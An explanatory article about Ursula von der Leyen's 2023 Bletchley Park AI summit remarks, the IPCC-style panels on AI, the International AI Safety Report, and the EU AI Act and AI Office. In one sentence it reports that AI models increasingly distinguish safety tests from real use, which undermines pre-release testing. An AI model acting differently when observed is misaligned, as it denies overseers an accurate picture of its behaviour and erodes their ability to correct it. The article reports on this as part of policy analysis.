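# Ursula von der Leyen's Speech at the 2023 Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit

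## What von der Leyen said at Bletchley Park

The AI Safety Summit was an international conference on the risks of artificial intelligence. The British government held it on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the English country house where codebreakers worked during the Second World War. On the second day, Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, gave two short sets of remarks. She argued that governments should borrow safety practices from older technologies and proposed a framework of four "pillars" for doing so. She also presented the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, which EU institutions were still negotiating.

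### The summit and the speaker

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted the meeting. About 150 representatives of governments, industry, academia and civil society took part, according to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). They discussed "frontier AI", the summit's term for the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can perform a wide range of tasks.

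On 1 November, the EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed to a joint text, which the UK Government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and resolved to study the risks together, but left each country to write its own policies.

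The leaders' meeting on 2 November was smaller. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), which states what the meeting agreed, lists ten countries and the EU, along with developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Mistral AI. It does not list China. Chinese delegates attended the first day, but the hosts did not invite them to the more sensitive talks on the second, which were mostly private, according to *Political and tech leaders tackle AI safety at inaugural summit*, an AFP report published by eNCA. The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI safety summit* (2023) gave the agenda in advance: one session on international priorities for the next five years, then one with companies, academics and civil society on action in the coming year. Von der Leyen prepared remarks for each session.

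Von der Leyen's office as Commission President limited what she could promise. The Commission, the EU's executive arm, proposes laws, oversees their application and represents the Union abroad, except in foreign and security policy, under Article 17 of the Treaty on European Union (European Union, *Title III Provisions on the Institutions*). Its President lays down guidelines for its work and decides on its internal organisation. The European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, normally adopt laws together under Article 289 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Even inside the Commission, the President has only one vote among 27, since commissioners take decisions collectively, according to the European Union's *European Commission* page. Von der Leyen could therefore make a case at Bletchley Park and describe a bill, but she could not guarantee that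 the AI Act would pass or in what form, and nothing she said bound the other governments in the room.

### Session I: lessons from three older technologies

Von der Leyen's text, *Remarks of President von der Leyen* (2023), is labelled "As prepared", so her spoken words may have differed. It opens with a tribute to the mathematician Alan Turing. She then admits that she does not know how soon machines will be able to reason, noting that some people say five years and others disagree. By February 2025, some expected models to approach human reasoning within a year, as she noted in her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025). In the 2023 text, she adds that the complexity of intelligent machines also makes it more complex to keep them safe, and that experience with other technologies can serve as a guide.

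She first compared AI with atomic energy. Scientists discovered quantum physics, which led to nuclear power, with its benefits and risks to society, and also to the bomb. She concluded from this that the scientific community's independence is essential. She wanted "objective scientific checks and balances", meaning researchers with the resources to evaluate AI's risks and the freedom to call them out.

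The history she gave is a reason for some kind of oversight, but it does not show that independent scientists made nuclear technology any safer. A more apt episode was the effort to put atomic energy under international control, where scientists spoke up but that was not enough. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a 2025 review, describes how the physicist Niels Bohr proposed such control to Churchill and Roosevelt, and how the Baruch Plan, the American proposal for it in 1946, failed.

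The two technologies also differ in who holds them. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) points out that fission requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, while AI models spread easily once someone releases their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Private companies build the frontier models, and in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), given the same day, Sunak complained that until then only the developers had tested the safety of new models. Scientific independence in AI therefore has to mean independence from companies at least as much as from governments.

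Von der Leyen's second lesson was that the world needs AI safety standards that all countries accept, and her example was aviation. She said flying became extremely safe because the industry learned systematically from its mistakes. Aviation treats flagging an error as responsible conduct, not failure. Any error leads to an investigation, the results are public, and the recommendations are always followed up. Most of this concerns incident reports, so it supports common standards only indirectly. In the second session she separated standards from incident reporting, which turned her three lessons into four pillars.

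Von der Leyen also made aviation sound more open than it is. Investigators publish detailed accounts of accidents, but *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) applies "protection and confidentiality principles" to the handling of everyday error reports. It defines anonymisation as removing personal details and anything else that might reveal who reported, including the name of the organisation. The system works partly because some of it stays private. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on AI governance, endorses Chatzipanagiotis's argument that AI incident reporting should follow aviation in separating reports from legal liability and giving investigations to independent authorities. It warns that without a division between operators, regulators and investigators, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. Von der Leyen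 did not mention that division.

AI also had little of the incident reporting and investigation behind aviation's safety record. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue inspired by aviation. In March 2025 it held 962 incidents, and its editors relied mainly on news and trade media because most incidents had no official investigation. Critics say that such reports contain too little technical detail for other developers to avoid the same mistake. The first killing of a pedestrian by an autonomous vehicle was an exception. Regulators published their findings, and a 2022 study by Macrae used these and other reports to identify 24 separate sources of risk, which tends to support von der Leyen's case. But that was a transport accident, and transport investigators were available to examine it. General-purpose AI can cause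 many kinds of harm in many settings, as *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) stresses, and no single industry's investigators would see them all.

Von der Leyen's third comparison was with cybersecurity. She said that organisations are better prepared for attacks when they share information, and that widely circulated alerts prevent the worst "viral spread". AI systems "also evolve and learn", so warnings about them would have to travel quickly too.

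The analogy is weaker for what happens after the warning. A security alert often describes a flaw that its recipients can patch themselves. An alert about an AI model might instead describe a dangerous ability that only the developer can restrict, and if the weights are already public, the developer cannot recall the copies. Companies may also be unwilling to disclose problems. The AI Incident Database borrowed from cybersecurity the practice of asking developers and deployers to disclose what went wrong. Richards and colleagues found responses for only 5.8% of new incidents since that effort began. This sample is limited to incidents the media chose to cover, but it gives little reason to expect companies to share such information unprompted.

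Von der Leyen then argued that nobody can test a complex algorithm exhaustively, so "above all else" developers must act swiftly when problems occur, both before and after a model reaches the market. This is probably the strongest argument in the first session, and it does not depend on any of the comparisons. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* gives a similar reason for monitoring models in use: new capabilities may emerge after deployment and cause kinds of incidents that nobody anticipated.

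"I hope that in 5 years' time", she said at the end of the session, "we will all have systems in place" to implement the lessons. By "systems" she evidently meant arrangements for reporting, testing and warning rather than AI models. Five years was also the summit's planning period. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a collection of roundtable summaries, records that ministers at a parallel roundtable discussed priorities "over the next 5 years to 2028". Her five years therefore end in November 2028. She set no intermediate deadlines and made nobody responsible for meeting the goal.

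### Session II: four pillars, binding rules and an AI Office

Von der Leyen began her second set of remarks by recalling that she had called "last summer" for a global approach to understanding AI's impact. She said she had "thought about something like the IPCC for climate", referring to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses published climate research for governments. She had proposed this idea in her September 2023 State of the Union address to the European Parliament. Since then, she said, the debate had been so intense, for example in the G7's Hiroshima process on AI, "that we see even more clearly what is needed".

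She then presented the four-pillar framework. The first pillar is an independent scientific community, but the speech does not set out a new IPCC-style body with members, a mandate or a cycle of reports. It is unclear from the wording whether she had dropped the September idea or folded it into something broader. She also did not name the "State of the Science" report on frontier AI. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) page on the agreement records that the countries present agreed to support the report that day. Her omission need not mean she opposed it, since the UK Government noted that all countries in attendance welcomed the report.

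The four pillars are:

1. A thriving, independent scientific community with the means to evaluate AI systems, including public funding and access to the best supercomputers.
2. Internationally accepted procedures and standards for testing AI safety.
3. A standard procedure under which developers or others report every significant incident caused by errors or misuse, and someone follows it up.
4. An international system of alerts, fed by "trusted flaggers".

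On the first pillar, von der Leyen said that the EU had built the largest public network of supercomputers in five years and already let start-ups and testers use two of them, Lumi in Finland and Leonardo in Italy. She did not mention access to the models themselves, which outside scientists also need in order to evaluate them. The third pillar is narrower than the aviation practice she described in the first session, where any error became public. Under this pillar, only "significant" incidents must be reported, and she did not promise that the reports would be published. She did not explain who the trusted flaggers of the fourth pillar would be. The EU's Digital Services Act uses the term for organisations whose notices about illegal content online platforms must treat as a priority, which suggests vetted experts rather than the general public.

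Testing was the closest of the four to the summit's own work. The UK Government reported that governments planned, in their joint statement that day, to work towards shared testing methods and to develop shared standards "in due course". The statement included no scheme for incident reports or alerts.

Von der Leyen next called for a culture of responsibility at the heart of the framework, which Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Ursula von der Leyen highlights issue of responsibility* took as its headline. Her principle for private firms was that the more capable a model is and the greater its risks, the more responsibility its developer bears. She wanted this responsibility to be traceable and built into firms' business models. The Bletchley Declaration contains a milder version, in which developers of unusually powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety.

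Von der Leyen argued that public authorities are ultimately responsible for citizens' safety, so there must be binding rules, and authorities must have powers to intervene "as a complement and backstop to self regulation". She compared the rules to guardrails on a motorway, which keep traffic on the road without blocking it. Her call for binding rules went further than the summit's agreements on testing, which rested on voluntary cooperation. eNCA reported that Britain's technology minister, Michelle Donelan, had told AFP that the event "isn't designed to produce a blueprint for global legislation". According to the UK Government, multiple participants also suggested that voluntary commitments would need a legal footing in due course.

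Von der Leyen gave the AI Act as her example of such rules. She said its basic principles were to support innovation, harvest the benefits of AI and regulate only the high risks. The law was "in the final stages of the legislative process", and the negotiators were discussing a European AI Office to deal with the most advanced models. She wanted this Office to follow the logic of the four pillars. It should work with the wider scientific community. It could help develop standards and tests for frontier AI, and run its own investigations and tests alongside those of private firms. It should have the power to act on alerts and to hold developers to their responsibilities. It would also enforce the common rules on the most advanced models in all 27 member states.

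The "coulds" and "shoulds" reflect the state of the law. A Commission President can reorganise the Commission's own departments, but only legislation can grant the power to enforce new rules against companies, and in November 2023 Parliament and Council had not yet adopted that legislation. The plan also fits the aviation model poorly, because one Office would both investigate and enforce, while aviation gives those jobs to separate bodies.

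Von der Leyen said the Office should also have a "global vocation" and cooperate with similar bodies abroad, including the AI Safety Institutes that Sunak and US Vice President Kamala Harris had just announced. She closed with a line about getting ahead by getting started, which she attributed to Mark Twain.

### What to check against later events

The speech gives a reader five things to look for, some of them easier to judge than others:

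- Scientific assessment: do independent scientists have the money, computing power and freedom to evaluate AI that she asked for? Whether an IPCC for AI exists is a separate question, which belongs to her September proposal.
- The AI Act: did Parliament and Council adopt binding rules, and can authorities use them to intervene when a developer's own safeguards fail?
- The AI Office: does it exist, and does it test models, act on alerts, enforce the rules and work with institutes abroad?
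- The four pillars: how far has each one come, and where? Von der Leyen described the testing standards and the alert system as international, so a purely European version would meet only part of her aim.
- The five-year horizon: are the arrangements in place by November 2028? She said "we will all", which takes in the other governments at the summit. The date falls within the term of the current Commission, which she leads and which runs until 30 November 2029.

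## The IPCC comparison and the International AI Safety Report

Von der Leyen proposed an IPCC-style panel on AI in September 2023, before governments at Bletchley Park agreed to support the "State of the Science" report, which became the International AI Safety Report. The two are easy to confuse because supporters compared both to the IPCC, but there is little evidence that her proposal led to the report. The report also differs fundamentally from the IPCC because no government approves its text.

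### How the IPCC works

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988. It had 195 member governments by January 2024, according to the IPCC (2024). They make the major decisions in plenary sessions and elect a Bureau, which gives scientific and technical guidance. Hundreds of scientists volunteer to write the reports, and thousands of other experts review the drafts. The authors assess published literature rather than doing new research, and they use defined terms to express how certain each finding is. They discuss what different policies might achieve but do not tell governments which to choose.

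Governments then approve each Summary for Policymakers, going through it line by line until they agree on the wording (IPCC, 2024, *How does the IPCC approve reports?*). The scientists take part to keep any changes consistent with the underlying report. Governments accept the long technical chapters as a whole.

This procedure gives governments a stake in the findings. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told a UN summit in 2009 that governments had approved the latest assessment and therefore had "full ownership of its contents". *Governmental Approval*, a scholarly chapter that quotes him, argues that the practice can also make some reports less relevant to policy. Summaries also tend to grow during government review and approval, by 17 to 53% across recent assessments.

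People who call for an "IPCC for AI" often mean only a respected panel that summarises research. The IPCC's government membership and line-by-line approval are harder to copy, and most of the AI proposals omitted them.

### From the 2018 plan to the Bletchley Park agreement

The idea was five years old when von der Leyen took it up. Canada and France announced on 7 June 2018 that they wanted to create an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, according to the mandate published by the Prime Minister of Canada. The United Nations University described the plan as modelled on the IPCC and argued that such a body could supply "a solid base of facts and benchmarks". Chivot argued in *French Proposal for an "IPCC of AI"* that the plan would harm international cooperation.

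The plan for an "IPCC for AI" became the Global Partnership on AI, which had a different purpose, to "bridge the gap between theory and practice on AI policy". Science|Business reported that the EU was a founding member and that Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, would co-chair a working group. Bengio later chaired the International AI Safety Report.

At the G20 summit in New Delhi on 10 September 2023, von der Leyen said the world "would need a similar body to the IPCC" for AI and that global work on AI must eventually reach the wider United Nations (von der Leyen, 2023, *Statement by President von der Leyen at Session III of the G20*). In her better-known State of the Union address to the European Parliament on 13 September, she described a panel that would study AI's dangers and benefits and include technology companies, scientists and other independent specialists. She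 hoped it would allow a fast, globally coordinated response. She did not say who would appoint the members or whether governments would approve what they wrote.

Several similar plans appeared in October. On 19 October the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman published an appeal, *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023). The same day, Fortune (2023) reported that British drafts for the summit already included an annual "state of the science" report, in which academics from different countries would summarise existing research. Sunak (2023) made the public announcement on 26 October in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, saying he would propose "a truly global expert panel", nominated by the countries and organisations at the summit, which should take inspiration from the IPCC. On 27 October, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023), including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, offered another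 IPCC-inspired design in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*.

The agreement of 2 November followed the British plan closely. The UK Government's *"State of the Science" Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) announced that Britain had commissioned Bengio to chair the report and would provide its secretariat. Representatives of participating countries would advise him. The report would summarise existing research on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI without making policy recommendations. The document lists the EU as a supporter, along with China and the United States.

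### Did von der Leyen's proposal lead to the report?

Von der Leyen's proposal could have led to the report. She spoke before Sunak, and the EU backed the report and later nominated an adviser to it. But the timing doesn't show that it did, especially since others had been making the same comparison to the IPCC for years.

Better evidence would be a British planning paper that cited her proposal, letters in which Commission officials suggested the report, or an organiser's account that credited her. A distinctive part of her plan reappearing in the final design would also be evidence, but the November agreement included neither of the two features that set her panel apart, which were seats for technology companies and attention to AI's benefits as well as its risks.

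The summit papers suggest that the idea came from Britain instead. The UK Government noted that it had published its objectives on 4 September, six days before von der Leyen's G20 statement. The first objective was a shared understanding of the risks from frontier AI. The government also called the report "the UK's initiative". On 2 November, Sunak claimed the proposal as his own, saying "last week I proposed". He said that the IPCC had inspired it and that the UN Secretary-General supported it.

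Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, gave a similar account to Parliament six days later. In the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), he said that the IPCC had inspired the report, but that officials were "slightly careful about the analogy" because it did not fit in every way. He also said that the second day had two tracks. Sunak chaired one for like-minded countries, which focused mainly on model testing. The technology minister chaired the other, for ministers from all the countries, which mainly produced the agreement on the report. Von der Leyen's remarks were for Sunak's track, which may be why she did not name the report.

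Von der Leyen and the British government most likely drew separately on a well-known model. Her public support may have made it easier for the EU to back the British version, but that does not mean she started it.

### How Bengio's team makes the report

The process for producing the report looks more like a large academic review than an IPCC assessment. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a writing team of more than 30 people under the chair. Outside specialists review the early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to senior scientific advisers, representatives of companies and civil society, and an Expert Advisory Panel. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including the EU, China and the UN, nominated the panel's members.

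The panel gives only technical feedback. The writers use comments "where appropriate" and have full discretion over the content, while Bengio has ultimate responsibility. Company reviewers of the 2026 edition included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These firms could therefore comment on, but not block, an account of risks from their own products.

The team has published the following editions:

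- May 2024: an interim report, in time for the next summit, in Seoul.
- January 2025: the first full edition, for the Paris summit that February.
- October 2025: a first "Key Update", on new capabilities and what they imply for risk.
- November 2025: a second update, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, on technical safeguards and risk management.
- February 2026: the second full edition, ahead of the AI Impact Summit in India.

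The 2026 edition covers "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had included. One of its more worrying findings is that safety tests before release have become less reliable, because models more often distinguish a test from real use. Yoshua Bengio, the report's chair, told Transformer in an interview for the launch that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year".

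The United States declined to back the 2026 edition, although its Department of Commerce had backed the previous one. Bengio said US officials had commented on earlier drafts. It is unclear whether they disliked the content or were withdrawing from international agreements more generally. The report was still published because it did not need any government's consent, but the refusal weakened its claim to a shared understanding, since most of the leading developers are based in the United States.

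The report also depends heavily on one government. Britain commissioned it, and the UK AI Security Institute provides operational support, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report. The writers' discretion protects the text from interference by British ministers but does not guarantee money or staff for future editions.

### The UN Scientific Panel

The United Nations has since created a body closer to what von der Leyen described in September 2023. The General Assembly established it on 26 August 2025, according to the OECD's entry on the *Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The Secretary-General drew up a shortlist and the Assembly appointed 40 experts. Minkara of the UN's Washington information centre reported that their terms run from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) said that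 the panel aims to be for AI what the IPCC is for global warming, and that its members serve in a personal capacity.

The Bletchley Park summit may also have influenced the panel's creation. A UN advisory body recommended the panel, and the countries at the summit had intended Bengio's report to inform that body's work. Bengio now co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, the Nobel Peace Prize-winning journalist.

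The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, days before a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva. The report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to its effects on the economy, human rights and children. Its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Bengio said in the press release, quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The next annual report is due for a meeting in New York in May 2027.

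Tony Oweke, who once negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, examined the panel's design in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations. He explained that developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The resulting resolution was vague. IPCC member governments settle their panel's rules of procedure, but the UN panel's chairs must write their own. Oweke also noted that four of the UN panel's 40 members work mainly for large US technology companies.

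A week after publication, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, argued that the panel had not established its independence from industry or states. The panel named its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions and published no declarations of members' interests. The critics could not tell whether governments would filter its texts or whether the panel set its own agenda. They also objected that the panel had a mandate to document disagreement but presented a smooth consensus, noting only that "no member endorses every point".

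Tucker and colleagues stressed that none of this proved capture, and one of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the advisory body that recommended the panel. They objected to missing procedures, which a new panel could still adopt. They asked for a published method, records of deliberations, visible disagreements, a conflict-of-interest committee with rules on recusal, and pooled funding. They also wanted a firewall between the scientists and the secretariat, which they placed inside the UN's digital technology office. According to Oweke, governments had been unwilling to accept that arrangement.

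The division of labour between the UN panel and Bengio's other report, the 2026 safety report, is also unclear. His team narrowed the safety report partly to complement the panel, which has a broader mandate. But the critics found that the panel also put frontier AI and catastrophic risk first and covered existing harms in less depth.

| | Von der Leyen's September 2023 proposal | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel |
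|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints? | Not specified | Member governments elect the Bureau | Britain commissioned the chair; governments and international organisations nominate advisers | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's shortlist |
| Who writes? | Not specified; scientists, companies and independent experts take part | Hundreds of volunteer scientists | The chair and a team of more than 30 | 40 experts in a personal capacity |
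| Do governments approve the text? | Not specified | Yes; summaries line by line | No | Unclear, according to Tucker and colleagues |
| Role of companies | Participants | Not members | Reviewers of drafts | Four members have their main jobs at large US firms |
| Scope | AI's risks and benefits | Climate science, impacts and responses | Since 2026, emerging risks of general-purpose AI | AI's opportunities, risks and impacts |
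| Permanence | Not specified | Permanent body since 1988 | A series that rests on the Bletchley Park mandate | Body created by UN resolution; current terms end in February 2029 |

### Is the IPCC the right model?

The main argument for the model is that governments negotiate better from a shared account of the facts. The United Nations University credited the IPCC with laying the foundation for policies that culminated in the Paris Agreement on climate change. Governments should also find it harder to disown findings they have approved. These benefits have limits. The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026 despite decades of IPCC reports.

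A shared assessment could also give politicians a firmer source to quote. In November 2025, more than 70 scientists asked von der Leyen to retract a forecast that AI would soon approach human-level reasoning. Bengio and colleagues were more cautious than she was in the 2026 edition, where they considered it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow, continue at its current pace or accelerate dramatically. Her forecast then gained support during 2026, when AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics, which takes sustained reasoning by any ordinary standard. That does not establish human-level reasoning in every field, and there is no agreed test for it, but the forecast no longer looks like mere hype.

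The most common objection is that the IPCC is too slow. Oweke put its assessment cycle at six to seven years. In the year before the 2026 safety report, the length of programming tasks that AI agents could reliably complete rose from under 10 minutes to about half an hour, measured by the time a human programmer would need. The report's leaders, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, introduced their first Key Update by arguing in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that even annual publication was too slow. The UN panel can likewise publish short thematic briefs between its annual reports. These are sensible answers to the objection, but the briefs receive less scientific scrutiny, whereas the IPCC's long cycles allow it to review its drafts extensively.

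A deeper problem is that companies hold much of the evidence. The IPCC can rely on a large published literature, whereas AI developers often know things about their models that outsiders cannot check. Von der Leyen proposed bringing companies into the panel, which might improve access but would also let them help judge their own products. The safety report's approach seems better because companies review drafts but do not decide the content, though it still does not oblige them to hand over data. Tucker and colleagues pointed out that the UN panel warned about developers assessing their own systems and then relied heavily on evidence from developers.

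A panel that only summarises research cannot fix this, because someone has to produce independent evidence first. The first of von der Leyen's four pillars, scientists with the means to evaluate AI systems themselves, therefore matters more than the IPCC comparison. An IPCC for AI could exist while scientists still largely lacked those means.

The last objection is that governments can soften or delay findings they dislike when they must agree on every line. Defenders of the IPCC reply that its scientists attend the negotiations to keep the summary faithful to the evidence, and that the bargaining gives governments ownership of it. For AI, the events of February 2026 suggest that requiring consensus would have a serious drawback, because the United States could have delayed agreement on the safety report's wording. Without that requirement, Bengio's team lost an endorsement but kept control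 of the text.

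## The AI Act and the European AI Office

When von der Leyen presented the AI Act at Bletchley Park, negotiators had not yet agreed whether it should bind the developers of the most capable models. They settled that question five weeks later, and since August 2026 the AI Office has had powers close to those she outlined. The law's rules for high-risk uses of AI have been delayed until late 2027 and 2028.

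### What was undecided on 2 November 2023

The Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021 as a law about uses of AI, with strict rules for areas such as recruitment and medical devices. General-purpose models fit that design badly because they have no single use. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), the European Parliament therefore proposed duties in June 2023 for all "foundation models", a common term for such models at the time.

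On 24 October, nine days before the speech, negotiators seemed close to a tiered compromise, with stricter duties only for the most powerful models. Morgan Lewis' *European trilogue session on EU AI Act concludes with questions remaining* (2023) noted that they still had to define a "high impact" model. Parliament's representatives opposed funding the AI Office through a management fee.

The compromise then nearly collapsed. Germany, France and Italy strongly opposed Parliament's approach on 10 November, according to Hogan Lovells' *The AI Act is coming*. In IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, recalled that he would have given the law at most a 10% chance that day.

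In a joint paper quoted in Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), the three governments called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models and argued that the Act should regulate applications of AI, not the technology itself. Under this approach, Meyer (2023) explained in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, the law would cover the ChatGPT app but not GPT-4, the model underneath it.

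France and Germany had partly industrial motives, arguing that the rules would hurt European start-ups such as Mistral. Germany also wanted to protect Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former French digital minister, led Mistral's lobbying. The creative industries supported the rules, largely because they wanted to know which works developers had used for training.

The three governments' position rests on a reasonable principle, since most harm comes from particular uses. But a small firm that builds an app on someone else's model usually cannot remove a dangerous ability from it. In another reply, which Meyer quoted, Voss said that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, which was what Parliament was asking for.

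The Commission offered a compromise text in November, and Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 8 December. The deal kept binding duties for all general-purpose models and added stricter ones for the most powerful. The governments that had wanted codes got a weaker form of them. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, developers of the most powerful models could rely on codes of practice to comply until the EU published harmonised standards. Von der Leyen called the deal "a historic moment" in the European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

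### Regulate now or wait?

Von der Leyen also disagreed with her host, Rishi Sunak, about regulation. A week before the summit, Sunak said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", which he called a point of principle. He asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

Sunak said the companies should not mark their own homework, and he promised a government institute to test their models, building on a £100 million taskforce. His best argument is that a government that learns to test models before regulating them is less likely to write rules that measure the wrong thing. This argument gained some support later, when the EU had to postpone part of its law because the technical standards were not ready.

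Von der Leyen wanted binding rules as a backstop. The best argument for them is that testing alone does not stop anything. Britain relied on companies granting access voluntarily, and a company can withdraw that access or ignore an unwelcome result. Legislation is also slow. More than five years passed between the Commission's proposal and the first enforcement powers over general-purpose models, so a government that waits until it understands the technology may have no usable law when it needs one.

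Several Oxford academics criticised Sunak's position in Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023). Brent Mittelstadt thought Sunak had ignored years of research on how AI works and what harm it does. He argued that waiting to regulate lets companies determine what governments can regulate. He pointed to the 1995 Data Protection Directive and to non-discrimination law, which set out society's values without depending on any particular technology. Carissa Véliz drew on the history of car safety to argue that no industry can regulate itself.

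Matthias Holweg thought fears of AI running out of control were misplaced. He worried more about systems that decide who gets finance or education, and wanted them checked before launch. He also expected companies to follow one global standard, probably the EU's, whatever Britain decided.

These criticisms are most convincing for the uses that concerned Holweg. Lawmakers can forbid discrimination without knowing how an algorithm works, but it is harder for them to specify a good test for dangerous capabilities. For frontier models, the AI Act partly addresses Sunak's objection by setting the duties in law and leaving much of the technical detail to codes that are easier to revise. That seems better than waiting, provided the regulator has the expertise to judge companies' methods.

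### How responsibility grows with capability

The Act turns von der Leyen's principle of responsibility into two tiers. Every provider of a general-purpose model must:

- document the model for authorities and for companies that build on it;
- have a copyright policy;
- publish a summary of the training content.

Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave (adversarial testing), reduce the risks they find, protect the models against cyberattacks and report serious incidents. The risks include cyberattacks, loss of human control and help with chemical or biological weapons, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

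A model belongs in the upper tier if it has "high impact capabilities". Because these are hard to measure directly, the European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

A common rule of thumb makes it possible to estimate that figure. Training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

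6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion = 3.6 × 10^25

The result is more than three times the threshold, so the extra duties apply. A model trained on the same data would exceed the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The true total can be higher than this estimate because, according to a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Act also counts later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

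The threshold is easy to check, but it measures the computing power used to train a model rather than the danger the model poses. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) listed three developments that undermine it: more efficient training, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. Each can produce a capable model with less computing power than the threshold assumes. The Commission can place a model that falls below the threshold in the upper tier, and it must update the threshold when necessary. The threshold was still 10^25 in the July 2026 text.

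The two tiers also apply von der Leyen's principle only roughly. The developer of a model trained with 50 times the threshold amount of compute has the same list of legal duties as the developer of a model just above the threshold, although the larger model should present more risks to assess and reduce.

### The Office she described and the one that exists

The Commission created the AI Office by its own decision in January 2024, before Parliament and the Council had formally adopted the Act that gives the Office its enforcement powers. Joel Christoph, a Harvard Kennedy School fellow, describes these powers in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026) as three steps of increasing severity.

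The Office can first demand documents and information. If these are not enough, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. Finally, under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission may request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Providers that refuse a request can be fined. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same limit applies to providers that break the rules, ignore a requested measure, give misleading information or refuse access to their model. Christoph calculated that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. For providers with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum fine is €15 million.

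| | Von der Leyen's description, November 2023 | The AI Office, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Remit | The most advanced models | All general-purpose models, and some AI systems built on them |
| Testing | Could complement companies' own tests | Can evaluate models and demand access to them |
| Alerts | Should be able to act on them | Can act on qualified alerts, which are formal warnings from the EU Scientific Panel |
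| Standards | Could contribute to standards and testing practices | Worked with companies and others on a code of practice |
| Enforcement | Common rules in all 27 member states | The Commission can fine providers directly |
| Work abroad | Open to cooperation with similar bodies | The EU belongs to an evaluation network with the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea |

On paper, the Office matches von der Leyen's description and in some respects exceeds it. But it is part of the Commission, which formally holds the powers to fine a company or seek a recall. A decision to remove a large American company's model from the European market would therefore probably be political as well as technical.

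### Enforcement begins

The duties for new general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm WSGR.

During the first year, the Office worked mainly through "technical compliance dialogues" with providers. The European Commission described these as its "first tool of choice" and planned to continue them after August 2026. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the code of practice, but Meta had not. Christoph noted that companies outside the code could expect more requests for information, which gives them a reason to join.

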